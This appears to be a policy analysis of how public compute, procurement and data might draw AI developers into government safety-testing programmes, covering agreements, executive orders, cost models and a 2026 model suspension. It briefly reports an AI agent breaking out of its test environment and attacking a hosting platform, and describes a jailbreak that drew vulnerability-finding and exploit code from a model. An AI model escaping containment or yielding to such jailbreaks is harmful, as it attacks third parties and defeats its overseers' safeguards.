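# Public compute, procurement and national datasets as incentives for AI developers to join safety programmes

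## What do governments offer AI developers, and what do they want in return?

Governments depend heavily on the company that built a new AI model to learn whether it is dangerous. Frontier developers, a handful of firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose models. Their staff are normally the first to learn that a model can find security flaws in other people's software or that it misbehaved during a test. The American and British governments have set up safety programmes to obtain some of this knowledge. A safety programme is an arrangement, usually voluntary, in which a developer gives a government or another outside body access to its models, its test results or reports of what went wrong.

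Joining a safety programme places a burden on a developer, and a greater one if its rivals stay out. Governments have three resources that might make up for this: computing time, purchasing contracts and data.

Public compute is computing capacity that a government owns or pays for and allocates to users. A company can receive it as compute credits, which provide computing time free or below the market price. A ministry could require recipients to let a public institute test any models they train with the credits.

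A procurement preference is a rule that makes a government buyer favour suppliers that meet a stated condition, or consider only those suppliers. A few extra points in the scoring of bids matter only when the bids are close, but a strict requirement excludes any supplier that doesn't meet it, whatever its price. Contract terms can have a similar effect. An example is the clause for AI suppliers from the General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency.

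National datasets are data that public bodies hold, such as health records, laboratory results or classified knowledge about weapons. In November 2025, President Trump directed federal agencies to work with technology companies and universities to turn government data into scientific discoveries (Beaumont, *Trump orders ‘Genesis Mission’ for AI companies to work on scientific breakthroughs*, 2025).

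A company that refuses an incentive such as compute credits loses the credits but, unlike one that ignores a legal duty, does not break the law. The United States briefly imposed a legal duty on AI developers. In January 2024, developers whose models posed national security risks began reporting safety test results and other information to the Commerce Department before release, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024). The department relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president impose certain economic controls on companies. Industry groups objected that government review would slow innovation, and a department spokesperson would not name the companies that had to comply. President Biden had created the requirement by executive order, and Trump rescinded that order on his first day back in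 office, less than a year after the reporting began.

The programmes that followed are voluntary, and across them governments have sought four things from developers. The first is access to models before release, often with safeguards removed so that testers can measure capabilities the safeguards might hide. The second is the results of developers' own tests. The third is incident reports, which governments want because developers have been slow to volunteer them. After an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment in the summer of 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, OpenAI and other firms disclosed further breakouts. These disclosures often came weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found the breakouts, as CNA reported in *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The fourth thing governments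 have sought is outside audits, in which an independent party examines a developer's controls as well as its model.

### The testing agreements

The first American agreements date from 29 August 2024, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. NIST, a Commerce Department agency, houses the institute. Each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after public release, and the two sides would do joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

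Neither memorandum was legally binding. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, compared them with SB-1047, a California bill that carried penalties for violations and that the state legislature was passing the same week. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the agreement and said it was important for this to happen at the national level, which Jackson read as a dig at the bill. So even in 2024, a developer could prefer a voluntary federal arrangement to the compulsory state one being proposed.

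In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which gives more operational detail than the 2024 announcement, reports that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other parts of government can take part through a task force that CAISI convenes.

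CAISI also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware) concluded that every major US frontier lab now took part, a count of five that leaves out Meta. The same article noted that CAISI has no permanent basis in law, and that some lawmakers had drafted bills to give it one but Congress had passed none.

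Britain started earlier. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. It tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release in June 2024. According to Jackson, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described the American memorandum as building on that work. The two governments had agreed in April 2024 to develop tests together. Microsoft told reporters in May 2026 that it had signed an agreement with UK AISI similar to its American one, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026).

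### Executive Order 14409 and the August framework

The May agreements came while the White House was deciding whether to go further. In April Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had identified thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, and officials drafted an order on vetting such models before release. According to Tom's Hardware, in *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early unsigned draft would reportedly have made the process mandatory, and a later one had a 90-day review window. The order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 has a voluntary window of up to 30 days.

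Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency then uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and insider risk. The government and the developer may then choose together which outside "trusted partners" receive the model early.

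Two details of the wording affect what a developer gives up. The 30 days are counted back from the planned release to "other trusted partners". Press accounts often used the public release date instead, which can be much later if a company gives selected customers access first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The period is also "up to" 30 days, with no minimum, so a developer that offered a week would still meet the terms.

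Under Section 3(c), none of this can be read as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The government therefore has no formal sanction for refusal, but some critics saw other sources of leverage. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that a government role in picking trusted partners could be used against companies in conflict with the administration, Tom's Hardware reported.

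The order gave agencies 60 days to design the framework. On 3 August the White House said the framework was final but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a start date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The next day, staff went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, citing three people familiar with the discussions, reported that only participating companies would see the details. In September, CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

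Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology, as Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, a Semafor column, argues that there is little to hide because nobody can yet certify a model as safe. It says the programme's real use is to give the government a head start on cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. That may be a fair defence of a classified benchmark, but it is a weaker defence of keeping the participation terms secret. Developers cannot weigh an offer they have not seen, and outsiders cannot check what the government promised in return.

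### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Testing agreements and the June order cover access to models. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for advanced AI, added outside audit. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The CAISI programme, by contrast, includes Microsoft but has not announced Meta as a partner.

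Republic World, in *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, quoted the one-page text at length. Each company commits to four layers of checks:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including whether it hacks into systems;
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes what they find.

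The signatories added that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. Trump called the pledge "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord establishes no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Findings under the third and fourth layers go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to send anything to the government.

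Trump announced a new body, the Super Intelligence Force, in early October, and it took on incident reporting. Four officials lead it, with Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as chair. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and vice chair, would build a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate delayed notification, but they discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting.

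By 12 November, Michael could report progress on national standards for developers' incident reports, according to CNA. The task force also discussed how to let operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy firms, report cyberattacks without fear of legal consequences. This would be a safe harbour, a legal promise that what someone reports in a programme won't be used against them. The account of the meeting mentions no equivalent for AI developers, who had received the warning.

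The Accord's signatories agreed to deadlines when they met officials on 3 December, according to the White House account in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. SpaceX, another Musk company, attended in xAI's place. By 31 December 2026, the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for the internal controls. By 31 January 2027, they committed to have minimum internal standards in place. They also "will aim to" have the board committee meet by that date to review compliance. This is the weakest wording among the commitments, although the committee oversees the other measures.

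### Did anyone pay for these agreements?

None of these arrangements includes compute credits, a procurement preference or a national dataset in its announced terms. Under the agreements NIST announced in 2024, developers receive safety feedback in return. NIST's 2026 announcement refers to information-sharing and voluntary product improvements. The published Accord promises no government resources. On the British side, neither Jackson nor Insurance Journal reported any payment. Only the August framework could include such incentives, though the order behind it lists protections for developers' secrets but no resources.

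That order directed agencies to look for grant funds for applicants developing AI tools that detect vulnerabilities, and to help public bodies, rural hospitals and community banks get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models. Developers can benefit from either measure without joining the framework.

The closest the government comes to compensating developers in kind is sharing classified knowledge. Under section 3, agencies share their benchmark assessments with developers "as appropriate", and CAISI can test models in classified settings with experts from across government. A company learns something about its own model that it would struggle to find out alone, and the government keeps the underlying data. Outsiders can't easily tell how much companies value this.

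Membership has not secured favourable treatment in procurement either. Anthropic was one of the first two companies to sign in 2024, but in March 2026 the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk after it refused to loosen its guardrails on autonomous weapons. The week before CAISI's May agreements, the Pentagon announced that seven companies would deploy their AI on its classified networks, and Anthropic was not among them, Insurance Journal reported. This is a single case, and the dispute was over how the military could use the models, so it does not show that buyers give testing no weight, but testing was not enough to protect Anthropic.

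Developers have cooperated more because of government pressure than because of what governments offer them. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that the labs saw a need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps" and also wanted to get defensive cyber tools to defenders sooner. In June, according to Forlini, the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market until the company had worked with officials on their security. This gave other developers a reason to cooperate, at no cost to the Treasury. Five of the leading American developers already submit models for testing without receiving any of the three resources, so a government that started offering them would have to ask for something beyond a signed agreement, such as earlier incident reports or the participation of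 companies that have not yet joined.

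## What does it cost a developer to join a safety programme before its rivals do?

The main burden on a developer comes after it signs a testing agreement, when evaluators need help from its engineers and access to its unreleased model, and when it must decide whether to tell them about a flaw that its rivals' models may share.

Staff and computing are the easiest costs to predict, because evaluators need people who can explain the model and machines to run it on. After a dispute with the government in June 2026, Anthropic promised technical staff to work beside government testers, dedicated teams for joint research and "a significant compute allocation", according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic gave no sums, but the company's size allows a rough estimate. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reported that it had about 5,300 employees at the end of September and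 more than $6.6 million in revenue per employee over the previous year. If 50 employees spent a month on government tests and their time were valued at that rate, the cost would be about $28 million. That is probably too high, since a company rarely loses its average revenue per employee when a few people change tasks.

Delay can cost a developer far more. A finished model earns nothing while it waits for testers, and a rival outside the programme can release its own model.

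The harm from exposing trade secrets is harder to estimate. Testers who work on a model with its safeguards removed may learn how the company builds them. Some people who see a model early also work for competitors. Amazon, whose researchers found the flaw behind the June dispute, sells Anthropic computing capacity and holds its shares, and Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that the big cloud providers compete with it through their own models, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

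Rivals may also use a developer's findings for free. A company that discovers and reports a new kind of jailbreak pays for the research and bears the embarrassment, while every other developer can patch its own model. Anthropic's June promises included evaluations and tools that the government could apply to the whole industry.

Finally, a government that learns a model has dangerous abilities may restrict it, even if nobody has found a fault. In June the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners because of the model's capabilities (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). OpenAI objected to making such arrangements the long-term default.

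### The participation condition

For a developer that cares only about money, joining pays when

*R* + *B* ≥ *C* + *D* + *p* × *L*

*R* is the value of the resource that the government offers, and *B* is the value of any other benefits, such as public trust or a say in future rules. The costs are *C*, the direct cost of staff and computing, and *D*, the cost of delay. Disclosure may also cause a loss of size *L* with probability *p*. In practice, *pL* is a sum of three products, one each for leaked secrets, findings that help rivals and government action. Disclosure is likely to help rivals, but the resulting loss is usually small, whereas government action is unlikely but can cause a very large loss.

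The condition gets easier or harder to meet as other developers join, because several of its terms depend on what rivals do.

| Term | What happens as more rivals join |
|---|---|
| *R*, the resource | Falls if members share a fixed stock, such as computing time |
| *B*, other benefits | Membership distinguishes a company less, but common standards may protect it more |
| *C*, staff and computing | Hardly changes |
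| *D*, delay | Sales lost to faster rivals shrink; sales lost because customers get a better model later remain |
| *pL*, trade secrets | Hardly changes |
| *pL*, findings rivals use | Shrinks, and can become a gain once rivals contribute findings too |
| *pL*, government action | Shrinks if officials can compare one company's flaw with everyone else's |

The first-mover cost is the part of *D* and *pL* that would disappear if every rival joined at the same time. A government can reduce it by recruiting developers together, which may cost less than compensating the first to join. The government would still have to cover *C*, any remaining delay and the risk to secrets.

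*p* should include only the risk that joining adds. Governments also hear about flaws from customers, competitors and independent researchers, so a developer outside the programme can face government action too. Suppose, for illustration, that a member has a 4% chance of a $5 billion loss from government action and a non-member has a 3% chance. Joining then adds an expected cost of $50 million, although the member's total expected loss is $200 million. If members get time to fix flaws before officials react, joining could lower the risk and make *p* negative.

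### What a 30-day delay costs

What a full 30-day review under Executive Order 14409 would cost a developer depends on four assumptions:

- the developer has a run rate (current revenue scaled up to a full year) of $65 billion;
- a new model adds 10% to revenue from the day of its release;
- 30 days is one twelfth of a year;
- the company loses the sales for good and doesn't merely make them later.

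The forgone revenue is then $65 billion × 0.10 ÷ 12, or about $0.54 billion. The $65 billion run rate is realistic for a leading developer. Financial Express reported that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, which scales to about $68 billion a year. The 10% is a guess. At 5% the forgone revenue would be $0.27 billion, and at 20% it would be $1.08 billion.

On these figures, delay costs a developer much more than staff time does. If each employee's time is valued at the same $6.6 million a year, nearly a thousand employees, or close to a fifth of Anthropic's workforce, would have to spend a month on government testing to cost as much as the delay.

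Forgone revenue usually overstates forgone profit, because a company that sells less also spends less. AI developers, however, cut their spending less than most companies when sales fall. Anthropic's prospectus describes its revenue as largely consumption-based and many of its infrastructure costs as fixed, NDTV Profit reported, so the company would keep paying for much of its computing capacity during a delay. The fourth assumption, however, overstates the loss, because some customers would buy the new model a month later, particularly if no rival had anything better to sell.

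The cost of delay comes only from days that government testing adds. If government testing runs alongside the developer's own tests and finishes no later, *D* is zero. If both start together and the company needs 20 days while the government needs 30, the net delay is 10 days and the cost is about $0.18 billion. Overlap is feasible. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes how the US government and UK AISI joined private testers and the company's own teams in attacking the safeguards of its Fable 5 model in the weeks before launch. Overlap requires the government to have enough evaluators to start when the developer does, and the developer to hand over a version close enough to the final one for the results to apply.

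### Models of a safety race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an influential early model of when competition makes developers cut safety. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI avoids disaster with probability *s*. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams.

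In a race between two teams that know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level *s*. To overtake, the follower must set its own safety level just more than Δ below *s*, for a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The follower therefore holds back only if *s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is thus proportional to its lead. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity rises to 1, the safety level falls to 0.2.

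This is a reason to expect joining alone to be hardest when developers are close together. If every team joins a programme that raises each team's *s* by the same amount, the ranking by *c* − *s* stays the same and no team loses position. Extra teams can increase the danger because they tend to narrow the leader's margin.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that danger can rise when teams know more about one another's capabilities. A programme that circulates capability scores among rivals could therefore intensify the race, while one that circulates vulnerabilities and fixes would reveal much less about who is ahead. Their model has a single prize, whereas real developers sell competing products to the same customers for years, and a company that comes second can still earn a great deal.

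A newer model by Nikita Tsoy, a researcher at the INSAIT institute in Sofia, deals with ordinary markets. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers one model provider that serves at least two competing firms, such as travel agencies with AI chatbots. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety. It then bargains with each firm over the access fee. Each firm chooses its own additional safety investment, and finally the firms compete over how much to sell. Accidents, such as a chatbot giving unqualified legal advice, cost the firms money. A firm's cost per unit of output is

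*c* = *a* + *b* / *N*^*β*, with *N* = *k* + (*n* + 1)^*ρ*

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* sets how much imperfect training adds to that cost, and *N* is the effective amount of safety training data. The firm contributes *k* and the provider contributes *n*. The exponent *ρ* reflects an assumption that a firm's data suit its task better than the provider's general data, and *β* describes how quickly more data reduce errors.

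Competition has opposite effects on safety investment by the model provider and by the downstream firms that use its model. Each downstream firm's profit rises when its own costs fall and when its competitors' costs rise, most strongly if their products are similar. A travel agency that makes its chatbot safer therefore gains partly at its competitors' expense, and Tsoy finds that such firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little, because its fees capture only part of the value that a safer model creates for everyone else.

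That underinvestment affects *B* in the participation condition. A developer counts only the benefits it can charge for, so it may reject a programme whose total benefits exceed its costs. A government resource could make up the difference. Tsoy also examines minimum safety rules. These raise investment at both levels, but strict rules reduce profits enough that firms might adopt AI more slowly or the provider might leave the market. Laufer and colleagues found in 2025 that weak rules could lower safety. Tsoy attributes that result to their simpler model, in which one provider serves one firm and downstream competition has no direct role.

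Neither model is enough to establish how frontier developers behave. Tsoy's main analysis has only one provider, so no rival can free-ride, and it excludes catastrophic risks. The older model includes catastrophe and rivalry but leaves out customers, fees and accidents that a company can survive. Together they suggest that a developer has commercial reasons to prevent everyday failures that its customers notice, but weaker reasons to spend money on preventing rare dangers when its rivals do not.

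### What companies did with their White House commitments

The voluntary commitments that the Biden White House obtained in 2023 provide the best record of what developers do after joining such an arrangement. Seven companies signed in July, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. Because the first seven signed together, none of them had to go first. The July text also covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time, so signing placed little burden on a company behind the leaders. For the September signatories, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best.

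*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. A company earned a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers searched by hand and with a language model for material published up to the end of 2024, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

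The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. They averaged 17% on this, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some of those companies mostly use other firms' models and have few weights of their own, so the score partly reflects a commitment that did not suit them.

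In the second commitment, companies promised to share information about safety concerns, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards with one another and with governments. Wang and colleagues scored it with four indicators: sharing with companies, sharing with government, having a forum or other mechanism for sharing, and using that mechanism to share information about risks. These measure whether a company has documented its sharing in public. A developer that told officials about every serious flaw but published nothing about doing so would score zero on sharing with government, and another could earn points for having a forum without sharing anything important there. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that only the commitment on public reporting required publication and that some companies may lack the authority to reveal what they have told a government.

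The six highest scores went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, and companies that signed earlier tended to score higher. This could be because willing companies join early, or because large developers have more staff to write safety documents. It doesn't show that the commitments changed anyone's behaviour, because the study doesn't estimate what the companies would have done without them. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report after about six months explaining what they did for each commitment. Such a report would add to *C*, but it would also help developers that do the work distinguish themselves from those that only sign.

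### The June 2026 suspension

The scores carry no penalty, so they provide little evidence about *L*. The clearest evidence comes from June 2026, when the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw two new models three days after their release.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. It released Fable 5 for general use with strong safeguards and restricted Mythos 5, which has fewer, to selected partners working on cyber defence. Amazon's researchers then found a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. The government learned of their report.

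At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order requiring a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model. The law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) describes the order as an "is informed" letter, a formal notice that an item is subject to export controls, and puts the time to comply at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

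The two sides disagree about what triggered the export controls on Anthropic's latest models. A senior administration official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. In this account, Anthropic brushed off the first warnings and lost officials' trust. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

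They also disagree about the danger. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic said that in its tests, weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit. Dozens of security executives signed a letter supporting Anthropic. One of them, Veracode co-founder Chris Wysopal, told Fortune (2026) that the normal remedy is to tell the company and let it patch the flaw, and that removing such models hurts defenders as well as attackers.

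The controls lasted 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 on 1 July. On the assumptions of the delay example, a developer would forgo about $0.33 billion over 18 days. The true figure was probably lower, since the models had been on sale for only three days. The advisory firm Forrester judged in *Total Recall* that most enterprises had not yet built Fable 5 into their products, so the withdrawal probably did them little harm. Anthropic's quarterly revenue later rose from $11.56 billion to $16.96 billion, but that doesn't show what it would have earned without the suspension.

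Forecasts made during the ban suggested a larger effect on financing than on sales. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, kept its central estimate of Anthropic's annual recurring revenue in May 2027 at $93 billion, but cut the chance of Anthropic listing on the stock market before 21 May 2027 from about 88% to 78%. It also expected Fable 5 to return around 22 July, three weeks later than the actual return. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic later listed the episode in its prospectus as a type of government action that could happen again and do it "significant reputational harm".

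Anthropic also made concessions to get the models back. It trained a new automated filter (a classifier) that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless coding work. It agreed to give the government earlier access to future models, to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to supply the staff and computing described above. This is the reverse of a compute credit, because the developer supplies computing time to the government. In his letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and leaves other developers without a common standard.

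The episode shows that *L* can be large. It is much weaker evidence about *p*, because Amazon found the flaw, Anthropic did not report it through a safety programme, and a developer outside every programme could have received the same order. The lesson for other developers depends on whose account is right. If the government acted because Anthropic was slow to respond, then prompt reporting lowers the risk. If it acted on a minor flaw without giving details, a developer has reason to fear that its own reports could lead to a similar order. Staying silent is also risky when competitors test each other's models. A developer will probably find *p* hard to estimate until the government states what it does with a reported weakness.

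Rivals were partly affected too. Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* reported that OpenAI had to stagger its release, and that Altman supported extensive testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

### Can going first pay?

Developers that cooperate early can gain benefits that later members don't, the most valuable being influence over the rules. Anthropic had some of this influence. It says it worked with officials for ten weeks while they developed the approach behind the June executive order, in addition to nearly two years of joint testing. After the suspension, it began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scale rates each jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easy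 it is to use in an attack and how easy it is to find.

A company that helps write such a scale can gain a lot. If Anthropic's tests are right, the June flaw would score low on added capability, because older models could do the same work. If the government had already accepted the scale, it would have found the export controls harder to justify. That would reduce *p* for Anthropic, but every rival that didn't help write the scale would benefit too.

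Trust is a weaker argument on this evidence. Anthropic received the order despite thousands of hours of testing before the launch, some of it with the government. Cooperation may still have helped afterwards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong, and officials lifted the controls sooner than FutureSearch had expected. We can't tell from one case whether a company with no history of joint testing would have waited longer.

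Reputation can also help with recruitment. Semafor reported that most of Anthropic's earlier fights with the White House had improved its standing with the engineers it wanted to hire. Those fights included the Pentagon dispute over autonomous weapons, so the benefit came partly from resisting the government. A developer that quietly joins a programme may not get this benefit.

Joining early costs a developer less if the law will later require similar work. In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report on their safety work and accept independent verification. A company that expects such a law to pass can treat joining now as paying early for much of the work it would require. If the bill fails, the early joiner keeps paying while its rivals do not.

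In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets the company's prospectus, or S-1, to mean that Anthropic accepts outside evaluators inside the company without waiting for anyone else, but would slow frontier development only if the whole industry took part. Embedded evaluators mostly add to *C* and to the risk of disclosure. A slowdown adds to *D*, and a developer that slowed alone would lose sales to rivals that did not.

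## How much is public computing time worth to developers of different sizes?

Computing time has a market price, so it is the easiest of the three resources to value. A government can estimate what a grant is worth to a developer, the *R* in the participation condition, by multiplying three numbers:

*V* = *H* × *P* × *u*

*H* is the number of accelerator-hours in the grant. An accelerator is a chip, usually an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU), that does the arithmetic for training and running AI models, and an accelerator-hour is one such chip running for one hour. *P* is the market price of an hour on a similar chip. *u* is the fraction of the granted hours that the developer can use.

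Suppose a ministry offers 5,000 accelerators for a year, or 43.8 million accelerator-hours. At an assumed price of $2.50 per accelerator-hour, the grant is worth about $110 million to a developer that can use all of it.

The assumed price is a little low for late 2026. In mid-October, companies were paying $2.74 an hour for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Newer chips cost much more. The B300, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, cost $7.19 an hour in late November, according to an index in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* gives a transaction price of $6.53 for the H200, an H100 with more memory, and $10 to $12 for small clusters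 of Blackwell chips from SpaceX, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis.

| Chip and measure | Price per hour | Value of 43.8 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed price | $2.50 | $110 million |
| H100, transactions | $2.74 | $120 million |
| H100, median advertised | $3.53 | $155 million |
| H200, transactions | $6.53 | $286 million |
| B300, index | $7.19 | $315 million |
| Blackwell, small SpaceX clusters | $10 to $12 | $438 million to $526 million |

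The same number of hours can therefore be worth more than four times as much on one chip as on another. Most large public machines in service use chips of the H100's generation or older, so the top half of the table better reflects what a government can offer today.

### Why a developer can use only part of a grant

Governments usually grant a fixed number of chips for a fixed period, but developers need computing in bursts. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working on one job for weeks, and then demand drops while researchers study the result. The 43.8 million hours in the example could also be 20,000 accelerators for three months, which would suit a big training run much better than 5,000 for a year. A developer that can't move hours from quiet months to busy ones loses some of its hours. It also loses the weeks its engineers spend adapting their software to an unfamiliar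 machine.

Shared queues waste more time. A research supercomputer may have hundreds of users, and a scheduling program holds each job until enough chips are free. Many systems also stop any job after about a day so that other users get a turn. A developer can save its progress and resubmit the job, but the job then has to wait again. Commercial customers won't wait, so a machine like this is unsuitable for running a chatbot.

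Many public computers are free only for open research. The US Energy Department, for example, lets companies use its largest supercomputers for free if they publish their results, but charges them the full cost if they keep the results secret. A company doing secret work therefore saves only the difference between the market price and the department's fee for each hour. The rule matters less for work that a developer plans to publish anyway, which includes much safety research, such as studies of how models work internally. Open-research grants therefore favour safety work over product development, even without an explicit safety condition.

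Security concerns on both sides limit how developers can use public computers. Trump's Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), requires the Energy Secretary to set up strict vetting for outside users and hold them to classification, privacy and export-control rules. A developer with many foreign engineers may be unable to get access for some of them. Developers also have good reason not to put the weights of their best unreleased models on a machine they share with hundreds of other users.

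These losses multiply. Suppose a developer spends one month of the year moving its software, loses 15% of the remaining time to queues and maintenance, and has enough permitted work to fill 60% of what is left. Then

*u* = 11/12 × 0.85 × 0.60 ≈ 0.47

and the $110 million grant is worth about $51 million. All three inputs are guesses, but none is extreme, and together they remove more than half of the value.

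### Does an hour lose value as the developer grows?

An accelerator-hour is not obviously worth less to OpenAI than to a start-up. Large developers can often use each hour more productively because they have better software and more customers waiting. However, they pay lower prices because they buy in bulk, so a free hour saves them less.

In 2026, scarcity raised the market price of computing time for everyone. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, published data showing that H200 rental prices had risen 160% since January and H100 prices 35%, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The Russian-language report *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives increases of 143% and 54% from the same data provider. But H100 prices fell about 23% below their January level in the first quarter before recovering.

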